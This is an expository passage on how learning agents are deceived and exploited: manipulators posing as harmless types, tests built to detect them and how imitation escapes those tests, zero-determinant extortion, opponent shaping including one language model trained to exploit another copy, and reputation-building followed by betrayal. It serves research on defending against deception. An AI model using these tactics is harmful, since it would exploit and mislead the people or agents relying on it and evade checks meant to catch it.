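Alon and colleagues' definition requires a motive, a false belief and a loss to the victim. The manipulator must expect to earn at least as much from the deceptive policy as from any other. For some stretch of the game, the victim must consider a false type at least as likely as the true one:

P(θ* | history) ≥ P(θ† | history)

where θ* is the type that the manipulator imitates and θ† is its real type. The false belief must also lead the victim to act in a way that costs it something and benefits the manipulator. The victim can't calculate this loss without seeing through the deception, so the researchers estimate it as the victim's actual reward minus the reward it expected. They add a fourth condition, that the manipulator reasons at a higher level than the victim, which is what keeps the victim from noticing.

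Other definitions do not require a loss. *AVCORP* (2026), which labels utterances with 37 tactics to detect deception in conversation, requires only that an agent intentionally cause or maintain a belief it thinks is false, in order to advance its own goal. Alon and colleagues' definition requires a loss but still covers some ordinary bargaining. Under it, a buyer who turns down an acceptable offer to get a better one from a naive seller is deceiving the seller. The estimate of the loss is also imperfect, because bad luck can make a victim earn less than it expected.

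### Twelve rounds of bargaining

In the iterated ultimatum game, a sender receives 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If the receiver rejects, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is a level-0 learner that considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random and ignores the receiver's responses. The other two are hagglers, which start near zero, then offer more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. One haggler aims to keep at least 0.1 for itself and the other at least 0.5. Against a haggler, the receiver does best by rejecting low offers until they improve. Rejecting a random sender's offers does not improve them, so the receiver does best by accepting whatever it gets.

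A level-1 sender knows this and poses as random, which stops the receiver from bargaining. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated the same game with hagglers that almost always open with 0. The manipulator opened with something between 0.1 and 0.4. Even the smallest of these offers changes the receiver's beliefs completely:

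| Type of sender | Probability beforehand | Chance of opening with 0.1 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.3% | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| Haggler that keeps at least 0.1 | 33.3% | 0.0045% | 0.05% |
| Haggler that keeps at least 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.0045% | 0.05% |

The random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers equally often. The hagglers use a softmax rule, choosing each offer with probability proportional to exp(*u*/0.01), where *u* is the haggler's gain if the receiver accepts. Offering 0.1 instead of 0 lowers *u* by 0.1, which divides the probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities in the last column.

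The manipulator can now cut its offers to the lowest amount the receiver will accept. If that is 0.1, the low offers don't correct the receiver's mistake, because a haggler would almost certainly offer 0 after an acceptance. Each further 0.1 is again about 2,000 times more likely from a random sender than from a haggler. A random sender would hardly ever offer 0.1 eleven times in a row, though any other particular sequence of eleven offers is equally unlikely. The receiver doesn't notice that this pattern is strange for a random sender, because it only compares the types with one another.

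Alon and colleagues report that the manipulator keeps 40% more than the receiver expects when the manipulator's minimum is 0.1, and 70% more when it is 0.5. These figures don't compare the manipulator's income with the receiver's, or with what an honest sender would earn. A receiver that thinks its partner is a random sender expects half the money each round, so the figures imply that it gets about 0.3 of the money in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

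The manipulator gives up little by posing as harmless. Opening with 0.4 instead of 0.1 loses it 0.3 once, and it can then keep 0.9 in each of the other eleven rounds. Similarly, in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) designed systems to mislead an observer that infers their goals from their behaviour, and the systems still earned at least 98% of the reward they could have earned without deception. Kim and colleagues intended the method as protection against hostile observers, but a manipulator could use it too.

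The bargaining simulation makes deception easier than it might be in practice, because it gives the manipulator the receiver's starting beliefs and decision rule. A manipulator that had to learn these could run out of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that it may take many repetitions of the same moves to tell apart two learners that randomise. The receiver's minimum also limits the damage, since a receiver that won't take less than 0.35 forces the manipulator to offer 0.4, even if the receiver never detects the deception.

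Removing the random sender from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because a manipulator can profit from imitating any type that the learner treats better than it would treat the manipulator.

### Reasoning one level deeper

A level-2 receiver expects a level-1 sender to pose as random, and it can deceive the sender in return. In Alon, Schulz and colleagues' simulations, a level-2 receiver with no minimum rejected low offers as if its minimum were 0.35. The manipulative sender with the higher minimum then improved its offers.

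But this receiver was slower to recognise a sender that really was random, taking five rounds on average, compared with two for the level-0 receiver. It did worse still against the simple hagglers. Its model of a sophisticated sender didn't predict their very low openings, so it took them for random senders and accepted most of their offers. The hagglers then had no reason to offer more. A few rejections would have revealed the mistake, but the receiver expected no benefit from rejecting a random sender's offers.

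Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, describes another response to deception that has a drawback. In his model of trade, a buyer shows interest in the item it likes less so that the seller will misjudge its preferences. A more sophisticated seller anticipates this and largely ignores the buyer's behaviour, so it also learns little from an honest buyer. Alon next plans to develop an agent that adjusts its depth of reasoning to its partner and the situation.

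### Testing whether any known type fits

The ℵ-IPOMDP defence leaves the receiver at level 0 but gives it a way to notice when none of its types explains the record. It checks each type separately after every round.

The learner first checks typicality, which is whether the partner's moves occur at roughly the frequencies the type would produce. If the type's moves don't depend on the history, the learner can compare the observed and expected frequencies directly. A random sender should offer 0.1 about 9% of the time. If the manipulator offers it in eleven rounds out of twelve, or 92% of the time, the random type fails the check.

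With so few rounds, this test can easily reject senders that really are random. The settings in the first version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), in effect fail a sender for repeating any offer. A random sender has about a two-in-three chance of repeating an offer within five rounds, and is certain to repeat one within twelve because there are only eleven possible offers.

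A haggler's next offer depends on what has happened so far, so simple frequencies aren't enough. For such types, the learner simulates 200 sequences of offers and compresses each with gzip, a file-compression program that shrinks repetitive sequences more. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ratios, which means the middle 80% at δ = 0.1 and the middle 40% at δ = 0.3.

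The reward test applies the same idea to the learner's total income, with limits at the ω and 1 − ω percentiles. If the manipulator offers 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the receiver accepts each time, the receiver has 0.6 after three rounds. Only about 6% of random senders would have offered that little, so at ω = 0.1 the random type fails in the third round. To pass after all twelve rounds, the manipulator would have to give the receiver about 4.6 in total. Without the test, it could offer 0.4 first and 0.1 from then on, giving away only 1.5.

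The learner permanently rules out any type that fails either test. When no types are left, it switches from its model to a fallback policy. In a zero-sum game, this is minimax, the policy with the best worst-case result. In a game with some common interest, it is grim trigger, so the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. Rejection costs the receiver money too, but a manipulator that can simulate the receiver will predict this response and has a reason to avoid triggering it.

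### The fallback in a zero-sum game

Alon and colleagues also tested the defence in a game where a row player knows which of two payoff tables applies and a column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. The row player wins the amount shown, and the column player loses it:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
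| **Table 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player that expects its opponent to choose at random plays Top in table 1 and Bottom in table 2. A level-1 row player can therefore play Bottom in table 1 to make a level-0 column player believe they are playing table 2. The column player then plays Left to avoid losing, and loses 4. A level-2 column player recognizes the deception and plays Right, so the row player loses 2.

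Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the bluffing row player. When it notices that the column player isn't behaving like a level-0 player, it switches to the row with the better worst case. In table 1 that row is Top, which earns at least 0, while Bottom can lose 2. Top is also the honest move, and the column player's best reply to it is Middle, so both get 0. Only the typicality test can work here, because neither player sees its payoffs until the end.

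### How the manipulator responds

In the bargaining game, the manipulator still posed as a random sender when it faced the defence, but it had to do so more convincingly, varying its offers to satisfy the typicality test and making some larger ones to satisfy the reward test. When staying within the limits was no longer profitable, it broke them and ended the bargaining. In one example, Alon and colleagues report that the ratio of the manipulator's total income to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

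A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the receiver earned more, since a rejection costs both players. To measure the receiver's own income, the researchers simulated 25 combinations of δ and ω. (One passage describes a small ω as stricter, but in the algorithm a larger value of either setting narrows the limits.)

| Sender | Receiver's average income per round |
|---|---|
| Genuinely random | About 0.4 with lenient settings, when it could expect 0.5 without the defence; much less with strict ones |
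| Manipulator that keeps at least 0.1 | Above 0.1 with most settings, and about 0.2 with the best |
| Manipulator that keeps at least 0.5 | Above 0.1 only when δ and ω are both 0.1 |

Alon and colleagues use 0.1 as the receiver's income without the defence. On that basis, the defence's best settings gain the receiver about 0.1 a round against the first manipulator and lose it about 0.1 against a random sender, so they are worthwhile only if such manipulators are at least as common as random senders. Even this may be too favourable, because an undefended receiver got about 0.3 a round from this manipulator based on the earlier 40% figure, more than it got with the defence.

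Against the manipulator with the higher minimum, most settings quickly led to permanent rejection. The receiver then averaged less than 0.1, and the manipulator also lost heavily. Permanent rejection could still be worthwhile if it deterred such manipulators, but the simulation doesn't measure how much the receiver would gain from meeting fewer of them.

The tests often misclassify random senders as manipulators because of how their limits are set. At ω = 0.1, the reward test rejects the lowest and highest tenths of the totals that random senders produce, so apart from ties, about one random sender in five fails any given check, and the check is repeated every round. The compression test adds more errors. In the simulations, the chance of wrongly rejecting a random sender stayed below 50% with the most lenient settings and rose to almost 100% with strict ones.

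Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits, which would allow a milder response to weak evidence. They also acknowledge that a good enough imitation would escape the tests. The tests detect a manipulator only once it starts to profit, so they don't protect against a single betrayal in the last round.

### When the partner has really changed

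The defence removes a type permanently because it assumes that a partner's type never changes. Suppose a haggler offers 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and then sincerely decides to offer 0.5 every round. The steady offers soon stop fitting a haggler, which would offer less after each acceptance, and are too repetitive for a random sender. The receiver would probably exclude every type and reject the new offers for the rest of the game. The reward test could contribute to this, since its basic form also fails a type when the receiver earns too much. Alon and colleagues suggest making an exception for unexpected generosity, but warn that the generosity could be part of a longer deception.

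Like a grim-trigger player, this learner can't be baited twice, but once its tests have excluded every type, it never cooperates again, even if the partner reforms.

Some methods allow for a partner that changes type. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes ConvCPD, in which a neural network looks for a switch in a chart of how likely each known type has been over time. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026), where "manipulation" means handling objects, considers a robot that shares a workspace with another agent. That agent may change type once, at an unknown time, and the robot estimates both the agent's current type and the probability that it has just switched. Neither method is designed for a partner that changes its behaviour to mislead. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a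 harder case, in which every agent is constantly updating its policy, so the record of past behaviour never comes from a stable source.

A learner that allows for a partner switching type recognises genuine change much sooner, but a manipulator can win back the learner's trust just as quickly. Suppose a partner is either friendly, cooperating nine times in ten, or hostile, cooperating one time in ten. As before, a learner that treats these types as fixed needs ten defections to cancel out ten cooperative moves. If it allows a 1% chance of a switch each round, its confidence that the partner is friendly levels off at about 99.9% over a long run of cooperation, and two defections bring it down to about 50%. After a long run of defections, two cooperative moves also bring it back up to about 50%.

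The learner can make the delays unequal by assuming that hostile partners rarely reform. If it puts the chance of a friendly partner turning hostile at 1% a round and the reverse at 0.01%, two defections still lower its confidence in the partner to about 50%, but it takes five cooperative moves to bring it back above that. It is hard to estimate how often partners reform, especially if manipulators pretend to.

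*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) provides some evidence from live play in GLEE, a set of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games that agents play in ordinary language. In the persuasion game, the agent sometimes bought from sellers it distrusted to give them another chance. Over 102 games, these purchases yielded a high-quality product only 4.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% for purchases from trusted sellers. Assuming that dishonest sellers would stay dishonest was therefore a good policy against those opponents, although the same caution had counted as a drawback in synthetic tests.

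The GLEE agent also limited how much a single offer could change its beliefs. Before this, one offer had moved its estimate of an opponent's patience from 0.819 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfectly patient. When the designers made early updates smaller, the average error after three consistent observations fell from 0.053 to 0.023 against one rational test opponent. A similar limit would weaken the effect of a generous opening in the ultimatum game. But it would only delay the deception, because the manipulator's later low offers also look more like a random sender's than a haggler's.

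## Extorting a partner that adapts

Extortion can work even on a learner that knows exactly what its partner is doing, whereas baiting and posing work only while the learner is wrong about its partner. The extortioner follows one consistent rule, under which cooperation is the learner's best response but the extortioner keeps most of the gains. One test for telling extortion from bait-and-switch is whether the learner would keep cooperating if it knew the manipulator's whole plan. An extorted learner would, because anything else would earn it less, while a baited learner would stop before the switch.

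### Zero-determinant strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They call the rules that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof where a determinant equals zero. The extortionate ones enforce

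*s*_E − P = χ(*s*_L − P)

where *s*_E and *s*_L are the averages of the extortioner and the learner, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. If a player's surplus is whatever it earns above P, a factor of 3 means that the extortioner's surplus is always three times the learner's.

The extortioner only has to remember the previous round. Here is Press and Dyson's example for an extortion factor of 3 in the standard game. In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0.

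| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner now cooperates | Average change from its previous move | Its surplus in that round minus three times the learner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the learner cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner can't keep switching to defection more often than it switches back. Each number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extortioner's surplus is therefore three times the learner's on average. Nothing in this argument depends on how the learner plays, but the learner's play does determine how large both surpluses are:

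| Learner's behaviour | Learner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The learner does best by cooperating every time, although the extortioner then gets almost twice as much as the learner. Pure extortion can't push the learner's average below 1, its safety value, because the two surpluses always have the same sign and every outcome of the game gives the players at least 2 points in total. If a manipulated learner averages less than 1, the manipulation wasn't pure extortion.

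A greedier extortioner gains little more and leaves the learner much less. With a factor of 5, the extortioner averages 3.94 at best and the learner 1.59. As the factor grows, the extortioner's average approaches 4.33, its Stackelberg value if it can announce a rule that reacts to the learner's moves. The learner's average falls towards 1, and at 1 the learner has no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the fair member of the family, with a factor of 1.

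Press and Dyson also prove that the learner can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds than the extortioner or by changing its strategy quickly. The delays that protect a learner from baiting don't help either, because cooperating later postpones the unequal payoffs without making them more equal.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose both players are defecting, and the learner cooperates once against the extortioner above, then goes back to defecting. The learner loses 1 point in the round where it cooperates. The extortioner then has a 7/26 chance of cooperating, and each time it cooperates, it has an even chance of doing so again in the next round. The learner gains 4 points each time the extortioner cooperates, for an expected total of about 2.15. On average, the learner comes out about 1.15 points ahead, and the extortioner about 3.46.

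A learner that keeps making small changes that raise its own score tends to end up cooperating fully. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run they tried, the extortioner ended up with its maximum score of 3.94, but they didn't prove that this always happens.

For extortion to work, the learner has to connect the later reward with its earlier move. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) argues that reinforcement learners, which judge a move by the rewards it has brought in the past, will generally miss these delayed benefits and so won't reach full cooperation. A learner that looks only one round ahead also misses them, which makes it immune to extortion but unable to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

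A learner could also hold out for a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game and note that it is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch". Holding out can work if the extortioner is adapting too. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) shows this for the case when the player holding out keeps its strategy fixed.

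People also give in to extortion, at least from machines. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games between volunteers and programs that used zero-determinant strategies. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortioners averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. The volunteers may have seen little point in punishing a program.

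### Learning to shape another learner

An agent can learn extortion through training, without being given any of this theory. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to influence how another agent learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced an early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. It calculates how the agent's strategy will affect the other agent's next update and takes that effect into account. Two LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers, because agents trained in the ordinary way had settled on constant defection.

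LOLA has to know the other agent's learning rule, and it looks only a step or so ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both limits with its method, M-FOS, which treats each complete game as one move in a longer game. The other agent, the learner, updates its strategy after every game, while the M-FOS agent, the shaper, chooses its next strategy to maximise its total over 100 games. The shaper doesn't need to know how the learner updates, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments it could see the learner's current strategy exactly. In a larger game, where two players collect coins on a grid, it saw only the effects of past moves. It still scored 44 to the learner's −25, whereas two ordinary learners scored about 4 each.

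In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) compared the results of such training with Press and Dyson's formula. They trained shapers against naive learners, which improve their own payoff step by step and treat the partner as fixed. The shapers learned to extort, even if they started by always defecting. Zero-determinant extortion fitted their final strategies well but random strategies badly. The researchers didn't expect an exact match, because their shapers maximised earnings over the learner's whole learning period, while the formula concerns the long-run average once play has settled.

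Shaping doesn't have to hurt the learner. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Their shaper got naive learners to do more than their share of the cleaning, yet those learners earned more than they did against shapers trained by other methods. Shaping methods are also spreading to larger settings. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method that handles more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information.

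### Where extortion and bait-and-switch mix

Trained shapers often combine extortion with betrayal. In Lu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The shaper, M-FOS, plays tit-for-tat until a naive learner cooperates reliably. It then alternates between an extortionate strategy and outright defection, and the learner's strategy swings back and forth in response. The shaper averages −0.51 and the learner −2.14, though the learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. Extortion alone can't push the learner's average below −2. The learner does worse here because it improves its strategy only a little after each game and is still adjusting to one strategy when the shaper switches to another.

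Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the lag. They showed the learner the shaper's next strategy in advance and let it compute a best response. The shaper's average fell to −0.71, and its strategy came close to pure zero-determinant extortion. Fast adaptation therefore protected this learner from the switching but not from the extortion. A learner that has to infer its partner's strategy from past moves can't adapt this quickly.

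In one of Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, the shaper and a naive learner played twenty successive games of ten rounds, and the learner updated after each game. The shaper encouraged cooperation early on and exploited it towards the end, when the learner had few updates left to respond. This part of the plan is a bait-and-switch, because a learner that knew about it would have withdrawn before the final games.

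Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a small language model to shape another copy of the same model over repeated 20-round games. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1 point a round each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it gradually until it was defecting almost all the time. The steady phase resembles extortion. By the end, the learner was cooperating with a partner that almost always defected, which is not a best response.

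A likely reason is that the learner had almost stopped defecting, so it no longer collected evidence that defection would earn more. Learners that began less cooperative took longer to exploit but ended up only slightly better off, earning at most 0.07 points a round. These results come from one 2-billion-parameter model that chose between two fixed words. A stronger model that could reason about its partner might detect that it was earning less than it could guarantee itself.

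The same training helped both players when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt, where the best outcome requires both players to take a risk, the average payoff per player rose from 1.30 without a shaper to 3.96 with one.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues let two agents that had learned to extort naive learners train against each other, and both became cooperative. When they then trained whole groups, the shapers came to cooperate with each other in groups that also included naive learners, but groups made up only of shapers ended in mutual defection.

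Weis and colleagues found that the separate naive learners weren't necessary. Their networks adapt within a game, while training changes the weights slowly across many games, so one network can be an exploitable learner in the short run and a shaper in the long run. In training, each network played half of its games against another network and half against random rules that depended only on the previous round, and it wasn't told which kind of partner it faced. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and its partner scored −1.

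The networks learned to cooperate with one another under both training methods Weis and colleagues tried. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The other was their own, in which the network predicts how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that turn out better.

Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. They trained a network only against the random rules, until it could adapt to them within a game.
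2. They froze that network's weights and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, using the frozen network's habit of adapting to push it into unfair cooperation.
3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other within a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the change until both cooperated.

Networks in the full mixed training showed signs of the same process. Before they settled on cooperation, they tried to extort each other early in a game and cooperated more later in it.

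Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the networks trained only with each other. In the other, they still played both networks and random rules, but the researchers told them at the start which they faced and, if it was a rule, what its probabilities were. The networks therefore no longer needed to infer this from play.

Weis and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to extortion helps cooperation emerge. If two agents are defecting and neither adapts, neither gains by cooperating. But an agent whose partner adapts can profit by rewarding the partner's cooperation, at first on unfair terms. When both agents try this, each also has its own cooperation rewarded, and both learn to cooperate more.

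*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) had already shown, with evolutionary models, how extortion can help a population leave mutual defection. Extortioners do no worse than constant defectors when they meet them, so they can spread by chance. But two extortioners with a factor of 3 would each have to earn three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. More generous players can then do better than the extortioners, because they earn something from one another and from giving in to extortion. Barring strategies close to extortion from the simulations lowered average payoffs at every population size.

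### What the cooperation depends on

The case for exploitability assumes that both agents can extort and that both are still learning. The payoffs in the standard game show why, if each agent either cooperates unconditionally or extorts with a factor of 3:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent extorts |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.91, 3.73 |
| **First agent extorts** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |

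Two extortioners are in a game of Chicken. Each has a reason to give in but would gain more if only the other did, and both do badly if neither does. They can reach cooperation if they concede at about the same pace, but if one stops conceding, the best the other can do is accept a payoff of 1.91.

Learning agents don't always avoid the collision. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged about −86 points in a game of Chicken where a crash cost each player 100. Two M-FOS agents avoided the crash after training in which their opponents gradually changed from naive learners to each other. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they looked only a few of the other's updates ahead. When they looked further ahead, they earned little because each kept trying to extort the other. Weis and colleagues' results also varied with the training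 method. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

Extortion may not have driven every step. The A2C network that exploited a frozen partner earned about 1.25 a round, but its strategy was irregular and may not have been extortion. The corresponding network trained with the researchers' own method looked more like an extortioner but earned only about 0.9, less than the 1 from full cooperation. Removing the random rules also removed partners that happened to reward cooperation, so that experiment alone doesn't show that extortion was what mattered, though the step-by-step experiment is stronger evidence that it was.

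In the experiments, cooperation emerged only when the networks couldn't tell another learner from a random rule at the start, and so approached both in the same adaptive way. This suggests a practical weakness, since agents outside the laboratory often know whom they are dealing with. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that recognition also matters in evolving populations. Zero-determinant strategies usually give way to less coercive ones, but players that can recognise one another can keep using them against everyone else. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) adds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, since extortioners then don't have to face one another.

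Weis and colleagues worked with two players, two moves and small recurrent networks, so it is unclear how far the result extends. Even if it holds in larger settings, it applies to agents while they train together. It does not protect the frozen network in their second step, which kept adapting within each game while its partner took the larger share. Because its weights were fixed, that network could not learn to extort in return. A language model that adapts to its prompt, but whose weights stay fixed after release, is in a similar position when it meets an extortioner trained against it.

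## Building a reputation in order to spend it

Many learners never meet the same partner twice, so they rely on a record of how a partner treated others, such as a seller's ratings, a borrower's credit history or a computer's trust score in a network. A manipulator can then build a good record with some learners and use it to exploit others. If the record is slow to update, the manipulator can betray many learners before any of them finds out.

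### An adviser who may be an enemy

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Suppose an adviser is either a friend, who wants the client to do well, or an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The enemy tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to make lying worthwhile.

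A simplified example has two decisions, the first worth $10 and the second $100. Each time, the adviser knows which of two options is right, and only an enemy adviser lies about it. The client gains the stake by following true advice, loses it by following false advice, and gets nothing by ignoring the adviser. After each decision, the client learns whether the advice was true.

If the client thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy does best to tell the truth first and lie second. The enemy loses $10 and then gains $100, for a total of $90. Lying at once would earn $10 and expose it as an enemy. Even knowing this plan, the client does best to follow the advice both times. The first piece of advice is certain to be true. The second is true 60% of the time, so following it gains the client $20 on average. The client learns nothing about the adviser from the first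 piece, because an enemy imitates a friend perfectly at that stage.

The enemy earns more by waiting only if the second decision is worth more than twice the first. If the second decision were worth $15, the enemy would earn $5 by waiting and $10 by lying immediately.

An adviser with a worse reputation has to be less predictable. Suppose the client starts out 40% confident that the adviser is a friend. If an enemy always told the truth first, the client's confidence would stay at 40% and the client would ignore the second piece of advice, so the enemy would lose $10 for nothing. If an enemy always lied first, true advice would prove that the adviser was a friend, and an enemy could then profit by telling the truth. In equilibrium, the enemy tells the truth two-thirds of the time. True advice then raises the client's confidence to 50%, and the client follows the second piece one time in five.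 This leaves the enemy indifferent, because a lie earns $10 now, while the truth costs $10 now and earns an average of $20 later.

The client still gains from this relationship on average, $30 in the first case and $6 in the second. Even an enemy has a reason to be useful at first, because doing so may let them profit from a lie later. This fits Sobel's argument that reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The outcome also depends on who sets the stakes. Atakan et al. (2020) mention both an investor who decides how much to save before taking advice and an adviser who controls the stakes by choosing the investments.

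### Why short records produce cycles

In the adviser example, a lie ends the enemy's credibility, but a partner can recover from a betrayal if learners see only its recent conduct. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a long-lived partner that meets a new learner in each round. The partner may be an honest type that always behaves well or an opportunist that does whatever benefits it most. Each learner sees the partner's actions in the last *K* rounds. *Lecture 14* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the model, stresses that learners don't see what earlier learners did or how long the game has been running.

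The model also assumes that the partner is patient enough to prefer staying honest forever to betraying once and never being trusted again. In the trust game described earlier, a trusted partner earns 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so the partner is patient enough if it values each round more than half as much as the one before.

Suppose each round is worth 90% of the one before and the record covers three rounds. The trust game then has this equilibrium:

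| Cooperative moves since the last visible defection | Chance that the learner trusts | Chance that an opportunist cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 50% |
| 3 (clean record) | 100% | 0% |

A partner with a clean record might be the honest type, and trusting it is worthwhile if that is likely enough. Once the learner sees a defection, it knows the partner is an opportunist. But the opportunist cooperates half the time while it rebuilds its record, so the learner breaks even by trusting it and has no reason to change its behaviour.

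An opportunist one move short of a clean record gains 0.92 points on average by defecting now, because the learner trusts it 92% of the time. But the next learner will then trust it only 49% of the time instead of always, and each lost chance to defect against a trusting learner is worth 2 points. Weighted at 90%, that loss is also 0.92, so the opportunist is indifferent, and the same is true at every earlier stage. Once its record is clean, it gains a full point by defecting and still loses only 0.92, so it defects and the cycle starts again.

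Trust rises through the cycle even though learners know the partner is an opportunist until its record is clean. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, in which informed learners benefit at the expense of the uninformed learners who come after them. In the example, informed learners have reason to trust the opportunist because it sometimes cooperates with them. It cooperates only so that it can later betray someone who hasn't seen its last defection.

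### What a longer record does

The same calculation gives the effects of record length:

| Rounds on the record | How often an opportunist's record is clean | Chance that a partner with a clean record is honest, if half of all partners are | Opportunist's average payoff, starting with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 round in 3 | 75% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1 round in 15 | 94% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1 round in 2,047 | 99.95% | 1.00 |

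An honest partner earns 1, so a ten-round record removes almost all the profit from spending a reputation. The opportunist still defects about half the time, only down from two-thirds with a one-round record. The longer record protects learners because it lets them recognise the opportunist, and they lose points on average only when the opportunist's record is clean.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, work through a similar equilibrium with a one-round record. They also explain that the cycle needs limited information, because a Bayesian learner with unlimited informative observations eventually learns a partner's fixed type, after which the partner has no reputation left to spend.

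These results assume that honest partners never defect by accident. If they did so in 5% of rounds, only 60% of them would have a clean ten-round record at any moment, compared with 86% for a three-round record. A rule that treated every visible defection as proof of opportunism would reject many honest partners.

The effective length of the record also depends on how much of it learners read. In Qingmin Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), customers must pay to see a firm's past behaviour. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last betrayal is further back than any customer pays to look, and then exploits its customers. In this model, even a complete archive doesn't protect customers if they only buy the latest few entries.

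Giving learners less information can sometimes help. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Ekmekci in which a ratings agency watches a firm's noisy results and publishes only its current rating, from a short list. Customers never learn enough to identify the firm's type, so the firm always has a reputation to protect. In one equilibrium, it works hard except during rare punishment periods when its rating is low. This depends on an agency that sees more than the customers do and designs the ratings to reward good behaviour.

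### Staying above the threshold

A manipulator can misbehave without losing its reputation if it can predict how much misconduct learners will tolerate. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which learners see the whole record but misinterpret it. The learners count good and bad actions and assume an opportunist chooses between the two at a fixed rate. A patient opportunist behaves well until learners start to trust it, then misbehaves as often as it can without losing their trust. If they trust it from the start, it begins by misbehaving.

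Computer scientists call alternating good and bad behaviour an on-off attack when a device in a network uses it to keep its trust score acceptable. Many systems calculate such scores as exponentially weighted averages, in which each new observation counts for a fixed share and older ones gradually fade. Suppose the rule is

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest conduct

where good conduct counts as 1 and bad conduct as 0, and other devices deal with a node (a device in the network) as long as its score is at least 0.7. A node with a perfect record can do the following:

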